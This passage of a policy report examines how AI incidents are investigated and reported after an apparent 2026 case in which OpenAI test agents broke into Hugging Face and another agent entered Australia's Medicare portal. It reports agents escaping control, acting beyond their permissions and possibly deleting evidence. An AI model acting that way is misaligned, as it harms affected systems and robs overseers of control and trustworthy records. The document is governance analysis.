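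The Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market, which gives OpenAI grounds to refuse questions about the attack and makes it unclear whether the company must report it. Legal experts quoted in the press think the exemption covers the incidents, though it does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official argued that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, "as happened in the case of Hugging Face".

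The official's reading is plausible, but it would let the Commission examine the safeguards around a test only after they had failed, which is oddly late for supervision. A developer whose model had nearly escaped would have no obligations to the Commission.

The Commission's right to information may also differ between models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, so the Commission can ask about it with more confidence, but only about 5% of the agents ran on it. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI said it never meant to release. On a narrow reading of the Act, the Commission would have a clear right to information about GPT-5.6 Sol but a doubtful one about the research model, though no court has ruled on this.

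### Evaluators by invitation

Developers have offered some outsiders access that no law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord and agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

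The accord is voluntary, so an auditor cannot use it to force a company to hand anything over. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* pointed out in October that nobody had decided who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or who they would report to.

Anthropic named Faculty, which the consulting firm Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty may well do honest work, but Accenture could lose a valuable partner if Faculty's report is critical. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their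 own money. In October, METR was investigating incidents at Anthropic.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment awaits agreement |
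| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

These assessors should see things that METR could not in August, including records of how models behaved during training. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the assessors' access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no outside authority can overrule the company.

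Access to staff is also limited. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read Slack, where OpenAI's employees write to one another.

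In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC. Whichever account is true, a colleague with doubts who heard both could easily decide that talking to an assessor was not worth the risk.

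The right to publish has been the hardest point to settle. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over the text. Anthropic replied that this was not true of all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their conclusions and what they published, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

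The November terms fall between these positions. Apollo says OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that rule, a finding about the main model in the Hugging Face attack would have gone to OpenAI and its board committee, but not to the public.

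Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that an assessment on such terms isn't truly independent. That fairly describes who holds the power, but an assessor allowed to report every refusal can still embarrass a company that refuses too often. The blogger thezvi welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The November announcements described work still to come, so METR's August report remains the best example of what an invited investigator can find.

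### Public testers and their means

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for their governments. They too depend on developers' cooperation, through voluntary agreements such as those described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The British institute has had far more resources. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the body that became its institute, and in 2024 the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one. By 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, and the American team was much smaller. The two sums cover different periods and predate the incidents of 2026, so they show only the rough scale of the gap.

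The $400,000 of computing that METR used in six days would have used 4% of that American budget. A government institute could afford a few investigations like this, but not one for each of the 80 or more losses of control that California says OpenAI reported. It would also need the developer's permission to investigate.

### Why developers set limits

Giving outsiders access to models creates security risks. A stolen copy of a model's weights can't be recalled, and outside tests can go wrong. OpenAI has disclosed that versions of its models with reduced safeguards reached the public internet during tests by the British institute and by Irregular, a security company. Developers therefore prefer assessors to work on company premises and equipment. This protects the weights, but it also lets the company know what the assessors examine.

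Trade secrets cause more arguments, because a fact needed to judge risk can also be useful to a rival. For instance, the amount of computing an agent can use affects how much damage it can do, but competitors could also use that figure to learn something about how OpenAI runs its models. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees observe the embedded teams and stopping evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Having observers would make it harder for staff to speak freely, while restricting evaluators to one laboratory at a time would make leaks less likely without hindering an inquiry much.

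Managed access in arms inspection is a partial answer, since it lets an inspector examine something sensitive without taking a copy. Under Transluce's agreement, the board's safety committee similarly receives the full report, while the public receives a redacted one. A government regulator bound to secrecy could also receive the full version, so that someone outside the company could judge whether the redactions were justified.

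User privacy is a strong reason to restrict access to customers' conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* describes a paid service for some business customers under which the company keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers. If an agent working for such a customer did harm, OpenAI might have no transcript to give investigators. Privacy matters less in internal tests, which involve no customers, although the transcripts of the July attack may contain private data that the agents took from Hugging Face.

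### Which records to keep, and who should investigate

Even with full access, investigators can examine only the records that exist. On 6 July, OpenAI responded to an earlier security problem by replacing the system the agents had been using to communicate, two days before they set up their main message board. The repair was sensible, but it erased the messages on an older board, which were evidence of how the behaviour had begun. OpenAI also could not supply exact times for most of the agents' actions within the time available, so METR's team estimated them and checked the method against 20 actions whose true times it knew.

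GovAI's proposal that developers preserve specified data would address this, and the July attack suggests what the rule should specify. Developers could copy the affected systems before repairing them, record the time of each action, and store the logs where the agents under test cannot change them. They could also keep the model in a form that authorised investigators can run, since METR could not test whether the main model would repeat what it had done. Such an archive would be expensive and attractive to thieves, so a rule might require full records only for high-risk tests, and only for a limited period unless an incident occurs.

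GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate accidents without an airline's invitation, and it can compel companies to produce records and witnesses to testify. Manufacturers lend it technical experts but do not decide what it publishes. Courts may not admit its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. A similar body for AI would need its own computing power and tools for reading transcripts. Otherwise it would have to analyse the evidence, as METR did, with a model supplied by the company under investigation.

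## Proposals for reporting AI incidents to international bodies

When an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, no law clearly required the company to tell the Australian government. American and European rules require reports only to authorities in America and Europe. Proposals to close this gap differ mainly in who would report to whom. Developers could notify the government whose systems their models have entered, governments could notify one another, or either could report to an international body.

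### Developers and the governments they affect

On 13 October 2026 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promised that the company would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that he did not commit to a deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

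The October promise depends on a company being "confident", so one that took a month to feel sure could keep the promise and still be as late as OpenAI was in the Australian case. OpenAI waited about a month then, and Lehane admitted that it should have been much faster. Some delay is understandable, because OpenAI found the case while searching 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of old data, with AI flagging material for people to examine, and some of what such a search flags will be harmless.

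A government and a company can reasonably disagree about how sure is sure enough. Suppose an early warning saves the affected government $D$ if the suspicion is right and costs it $C$ in wasted work if it is wrong. If $q$ is the chance that the suspicion is right, the government wants the warning when

$$q > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

With invented values of $D=90$ and $C=10$, the government would want to know as soon as the chance reached 10%. If the company loses 30 in embarrassment from a false alarm and gains 20 in goodwill from a correct early warning, it will wait until the chance is 60%. Getting from 10% to 60% can take weeks of investigation, and both sides may call the timing they want "immediate". A deadline running from the first credible suspicion would settle the matter in the government's favour.

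Lehane said that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to hear as soon as the company knows. He favoured rules set by law, with each government choosing its own deadline, and eventually international standards like those for reporting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI is drafting reporting protocols with Australia, and Anthropic has signed an agreement with Singapore that includes incident response. Smaller governments without such agreements still depend on companies to find the right contact.

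Direct notice is the fastest route because it takes one message from the people who know about a break-in to the people who can change the passwords. The recipient can also check part of the report against its own server logs, but it can't see what the agent did elsewhere or how many similar cases the company decided not to mention.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to notify each other of AI incidents at a summit in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" on 25 September, and China's State Council confirmed one for "AI incidents" the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term (Khaleej Times' *US, China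 to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026), but the Chinese text does not mention such an agreement. The difference is probably political, but it means the two governments have not publicly agreed on a name for what the channel covers.

The United States and China have not defined an incident for the alert system they are discussing. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, described a system for incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). By 10 November he was speaking of alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). An AI agent copying a hospital's patient records would be a serious incident, but it might not threaten national security. As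 of 17 November, public documents did not specify what would count as reportable, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Outside experts have proposed different triggers for the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson would include deliberate attacks using AI as well as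 accidents. But a government won't announce its own attack, so for deliberate attacks the channel could carry only complaints, denials and warnings about third parties.

Accidents are the stronger case for a channel, because the other side may mistake one for an attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in one country, it is unclear how the other would show that it was not attacking (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

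A phone call may not be enough to show that an AI incident was an accident. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American company's AI agents in a power network, and officials in Beijing think an attack and an accident equally likely. The US government then calls to say it was an accident. An innocent government would certainly say so, but a guilty one might too, perhaps 80% of the time, so the officials should lower their estimate of an attack only from 50% to 44%. A warning that arrives before the engineers have noticed anything is much stronger evidence, because an attacker would rarely reveal its own operation. If attackers sent such a warning 5% of the time and innocent governments managed to send one half the time, the estimate would fall to 9%. These numbers are invented, but a reporting channel will reduce suspicion most when the warning arrives before the other country detects the incident.

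A government can send the message first only if its own companies report to it quickly. Triolo said that both countries would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that companies in neither country now supply the information a channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires companies to supply it, and the main federal centre for testing AI has only $15 million a year, which limits how well the government could check companies' reports.

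China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among its internet regulator, its economic planning commission, two ministries and other agencies. Lee and Hedlin point out that many of the people with the most technical experience work in private research institutes, which can't demand a company's internal records. They suggest that the internet regulator define what companies must report and how, while technical bodies develop the tests.

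The companies have no public role in the channel. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and no official in Washington could have done it faster. A duty officer who receives a question from Beijing outside office hours will need a phone number for someone at the developer who can read the logs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but no written statement from the talks mentions this (VOA's *US, China leaders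 agree on human control of military SI*). According to the Chinese account, Xi called for stronger communication and coordination on AI risks (The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan*, 2026).

Officials planned a separate round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. They were preparing it within the two countries' trade consultations. It is unclear whether that round settled the triggers, the contacts or anything else about the channel.

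### The debate in the Security Council

On 23 September, two days before the White House announced the channel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for broader measures, including international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents, common standards for testing models, stronger verification, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for "accurate and speedy" incident reporting and secure channels, both governmental and private (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Press accounts of the speeches contain no details on which body should receive reports, what should trigger a report or who could check it.

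The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). At the Council, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body. Kratsios wanted governments to build their own expertise and to limit international cooperation to sharing best practices.

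China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, wanted an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

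The American and Chinese positions are further apart on regulation than on notification. The United States agreed to exchange alerts with China within two days of rejecting a global regulator. Although Washington would not accept an inspectorate, it might therefore accept an international office that only received and passed on notices. The administration has not said that it would. China supports emergency mechanisms, but that doesn't mean it would let foreigners examine its developers' records, and nothing in the debate tested whether it would.

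The UN Security Council would be an awkward place to send AI incident reports. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, could each veto any binding response to protect their own companies, as Russia used its veto to protect Syria.

### A common form for reports

A receiving office would also need comparable reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has designed a template with 29 fields, seven of them mandatory, in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). The fields cover what happened and when, the type and severity of the harm, who was affected, and which AI system was involved.

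The template builds on definitions the OECD published in 2024. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. A category for hazards allows near misses to be recorded, which a law based on injuries does not cover.

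A shared reporting form helps most when no single report looks alarming. For example, regulators in Japan, Canada and France might each receive one report of an AI agent escaping through the same faulty software. If the three reports used the same fields, a simple search could link them. Otherwise, someone would have to read all the reports to notice the connection.

The OECD's template does not require anyone to report incidents, and the OECD cannot inspect developers. Its public monitor of AI incidents draws mainly on news stories, so it mostly contains cases that have already become public. China is not an OECD member, but it could adopt the template without joining.

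### Deciding what deserves an international response

Even with a common form, someone has to decide which reports to send abroad. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for this decision and tests them on ten incidents. Assessors work through the criteria in order and reach one of three outcomes: "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if other countries should receive information or help, and "discard" if it needs no international response.

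The Hugging Face attack was not among the ten. The following table applies the criteria to it.

| Criterion | What assessors decide | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Whether AI helped cause the incident, and how certain that is | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Whether existing law excludes it, as with military uses | Disputed, because the EU's AI Act generally exempts testing |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether a model helped with mass-casualty weapons, someone took the weights, or the developer lost control | Yes, once OpenAI traced the agents to itself |
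| 4. Pattern | Whether earlier incidents had the same root cause | Possibly the takeover of DseWiki in May, not yet public |
| 5. Harm | Whether a recognised harm reached the top two levels, severe or catastrophic | Real harm, but probably below those levels |
| 6. Spread | Whether containing it requires several countries | Arguable, since the site has users worldwide |
| 7. Irreversibility | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others | None known |
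| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrow escape revealed a weakness that others share | Yes |

On 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, the case would probably have earned an alert under the eighth criterion, because nobody could yet say that a developer had lost control. After OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, the third criterion would have triggered immediate escalation, without proof of serious harm. California's law, by contrast, produced no mandatory report.

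That is an improvement, but the third criterion may catch too much. California says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. If every case counted, each would have led to a call for international coordination, all from one company's tests, and officials would soon stop treating such calls as urgent. The criterion needs a definition of "loss of control" that distinguishes an agent in someone else's network from one that ignored an instruction for a few seconds.

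The second criterion has a different weakness. Gomez and colleagues defer to existing law instead of proposing their own exclusions, so an assessor who accepted the EU's exemption for testing would discard the attack before reaching the third criterion.

In the paper's trial, five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The clearest of the five escalated cases was an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted it. This case shows a limit of the US–China channel, because an American notice would have gone to the government suspected of sponsoring the campaign.

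One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into its database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The researchers did little harm, but a criminal could have done much more.

Laws that define incidents individually often miss harm that builds up across many of them. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Together these images are a severe harm, even though each might rate as moderate on its own. The fourth criterion therefore lets assessors group incidents with the same cause, as EU rules for banks already require for computer failures. Thresholds can also fall between "any serious harm" and California's 50 casualties or $1 billion. The EU bank rules, for example, use measures such as 100,000 affected clients,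 more than 24 hours of disruption, or effects in two or more EU countries.

Other harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Reporting this every week would be pointless, but never reporting it would hide a large problem. Gomez and colleagues propose following the example of banks, which expect some fraud and issue an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. If regulators accepted 0.07% as the normal level and allowed a rise of a fifth, a developer would have to report when the share passed 0.084%. Regulators would need agreed definitions and continuous data to do this across companies, which they lack.

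The researchers who wrote the criteria also chose the incidents and judged the results, which weakens the trial as evidence. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. In two of the five escalated cases, the deepfakes and the psychological harm to chatbot users, no single type of harm reached the severe level on their scale, so escalation depended on how they added the harms together. They also found that developers hold nearly all the early evidence for most kinds of incident and have the least incentive to report it, which they consider an argument for mandatory reporting.

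### An inspectorate for AI

An inspectorate could look for violations without waiting for developers to report them. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like the IAEA, and later proposals have set out what such a body might do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips, checked how their owners used them and banned the largest training runs.

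Chips take the place of uranium in this plan. The treaty would ban training that uses more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to put it under monitoring. If an H100 performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

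or about five years, to reach the limit. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about a month.

Inspectors could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, by comparing what a country should have with what they find. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could get a production figure from the manufacturers' sales records instead of relying on the inspected state, an advantage the IAEA never had with Iran's centrifuges.

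Such an inspectorate could plausibly detect a large undeclared data centre, a missing shipment of chips or a prohibited training run on monitored machines. It would have trouble with chips sold before tracking began and with methods that produce equally capable AI with less computing. If those methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a cluster too small to matter today would be nine times as effective in two years. Scher and colleagues concede that such advances could weaken the agreement.

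Counting chips would not have detected the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was entitled to own the chips and run the model. The breach lay in what the agents did, so a treaty on incidents would also have to give inspectors access to logs and staff.

The political obstacles are even larger. The United States has rejected a global regulator, Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist. An inspectorate would have more trouble with follow-through than the IAEA does, because its founders would be the two states it most needed to restrain.

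### Checking through the hardware

Some checks could take place inside the data centre without inspectors seeing confidential information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper proposes combining several so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat.

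In one common design, a device beside the chips records a fingerprint of the data going in and out, a short code that doesn't reveal the data but changes if anyone alters it. The developer declares which programs it ran. Inspectors pick stretches of work at random, rerun the declared programs on a machine that both sides trust, and compare the new fingerprints with the recorded ones.

Like other sampling, random checks of a data centre's work are best at detecting large violations. If 2% of the work is an undeclared training run, 200 checks have a 98% chance of finding it. If the undeclared work is only 0.02%, the chance is 4%. Training a frontier model takes so much computing that it would be hard to hide from these checks, but a small group of harmful agents takes so little that they would probably miss it.

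Inspectors also could not tell from matching fingerprints whether the work was safe. In July OpenAI could truthfully have declared that it was running certain models in a hacking test, and every fingerprint would have matched. But such records could help a later investigation. METR's team could not rule out that agents had deleted evidence. If a separate device that the agents could not reach had fingerprinted every transcript, investigators could have checked whether any were missing or rewritten.

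Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of these technologies, and that the technologies need safeguards against abuse. A government might fear that a rival had hidden a way to spy on its chips or switch them off. The devices also provide no information about undeclared chips, so hardware checks need an inspectorate or some other way to look for hidden data centres.

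### Four questions

The table compares the proposals on access, channel, independent checking and follow-through.

| Proposal | Guaranteed access? | Named and protected channel? | Independent check of a report? | Does anything follow a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tells the affected government | No | In a few countries, still under negotiation | In part, from the victim's own logs | Only under that country's law |
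| US–China channel | No | Agreed, but with no public contacts or rules on secrecy | None announced | None announced |
| International reporting, as Amodei proposed | Not specified | No recipient specified | He asked for stronger verification, without details | Not specified |
| OECD framework | No | No, it is a common form | No | No |
| Escalation criteria of Gomez and colleagues | No | No recipient specified | No | An alert or a call for coordination |
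| Inspectorate modelled on the IAEA | Yes, if states ratify it | Yes, if states create one | Yes, for chips and large training runs | Only if powerful members act |
| Hardware verification | Only to monitored chips | No, it does not carry reports | Yes, for declared computing | Depends on the agreement it serves |

Governments could start any of the first five proposals within months, but none of these gives outsiders a right to see anything. The other two do, but they would take years of engineering or diplomacy. They would also mainly check the size of training runs, whereas the known incidents of 2026 involved how AI agents behaved.

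### Would a voluntary channel stay empty?

Supporters of a modest start argue that nothing stronger is available. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing points out that the two sides need only recognise that they share vulnerabilities to set up a notification system; they don't have to trust each other first. Named contacts and agreed procedures would help them clarify facts in the first hours of a crisis. Confidentiality should also help, as it seems to have done with American pilots and with governments that share intelligence with the IAEA.

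Governments have a discouraging record with similar arrangements. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing until detectors at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation two days later. Members of the treaty against biological weapons have promised since the 1980s to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but in most years fewer than half have done so. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the US–China mechanism is easily within reach but doubts that the two sides will use it effectively.

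Pilots can also escape a penalty by reporting, whereas no one can fine the United States or China for silence. A government does risk something else, which is that the other side will discover the incident and take it for an attack. Let $L$ be the embarrassment of an incident becoming known, $M$ the cost of a misunderstanding that a timely warning would prevent, and $p$ the chance that the other side finds out for itself. Reporting is then worthwhile if

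$$L \le p\,(L+M)$$

With $L=10$ and $M=40$, a government should report whenever the chance of discovery is at least 20%. Agents inside another country's power grid may well meet that threshold, since the victim can find them and will be alarmed. But if agents escape their controls and never leave the developer's own systems, the other country will probably not find out, and would have little to misunderstand if it did. With $p=0.02$ and $M=0$, the expected loss is 10 if the government reports and 0.2 if it stays silent.

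Each side therefore seems right about a different kind of incident. A voluntary channel has a fair chance of receiving reports of accidents that cross borders, and preventing one accident from being misread could justify the whole effort. It will probably receive no reports of near misses inside laboratories, from which other developers could learn most. To share those, governments would first have to require developers to report them domestically, and would then need a reason to pass on what they learned.

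Even without a treaty, governments could make AI incidents harder to conceal. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, sent test messages every hour so that they would find any fault before they needed the line in a crisis. The United States and China could do the same and add a monthly message that either lists incidents or states that the sender knows of none. An honest government could make such a statement with almost no effort, but one that wanted to hide an incident would have to lie in writing each month and risk a defector, a journalist or the victim later proving it.
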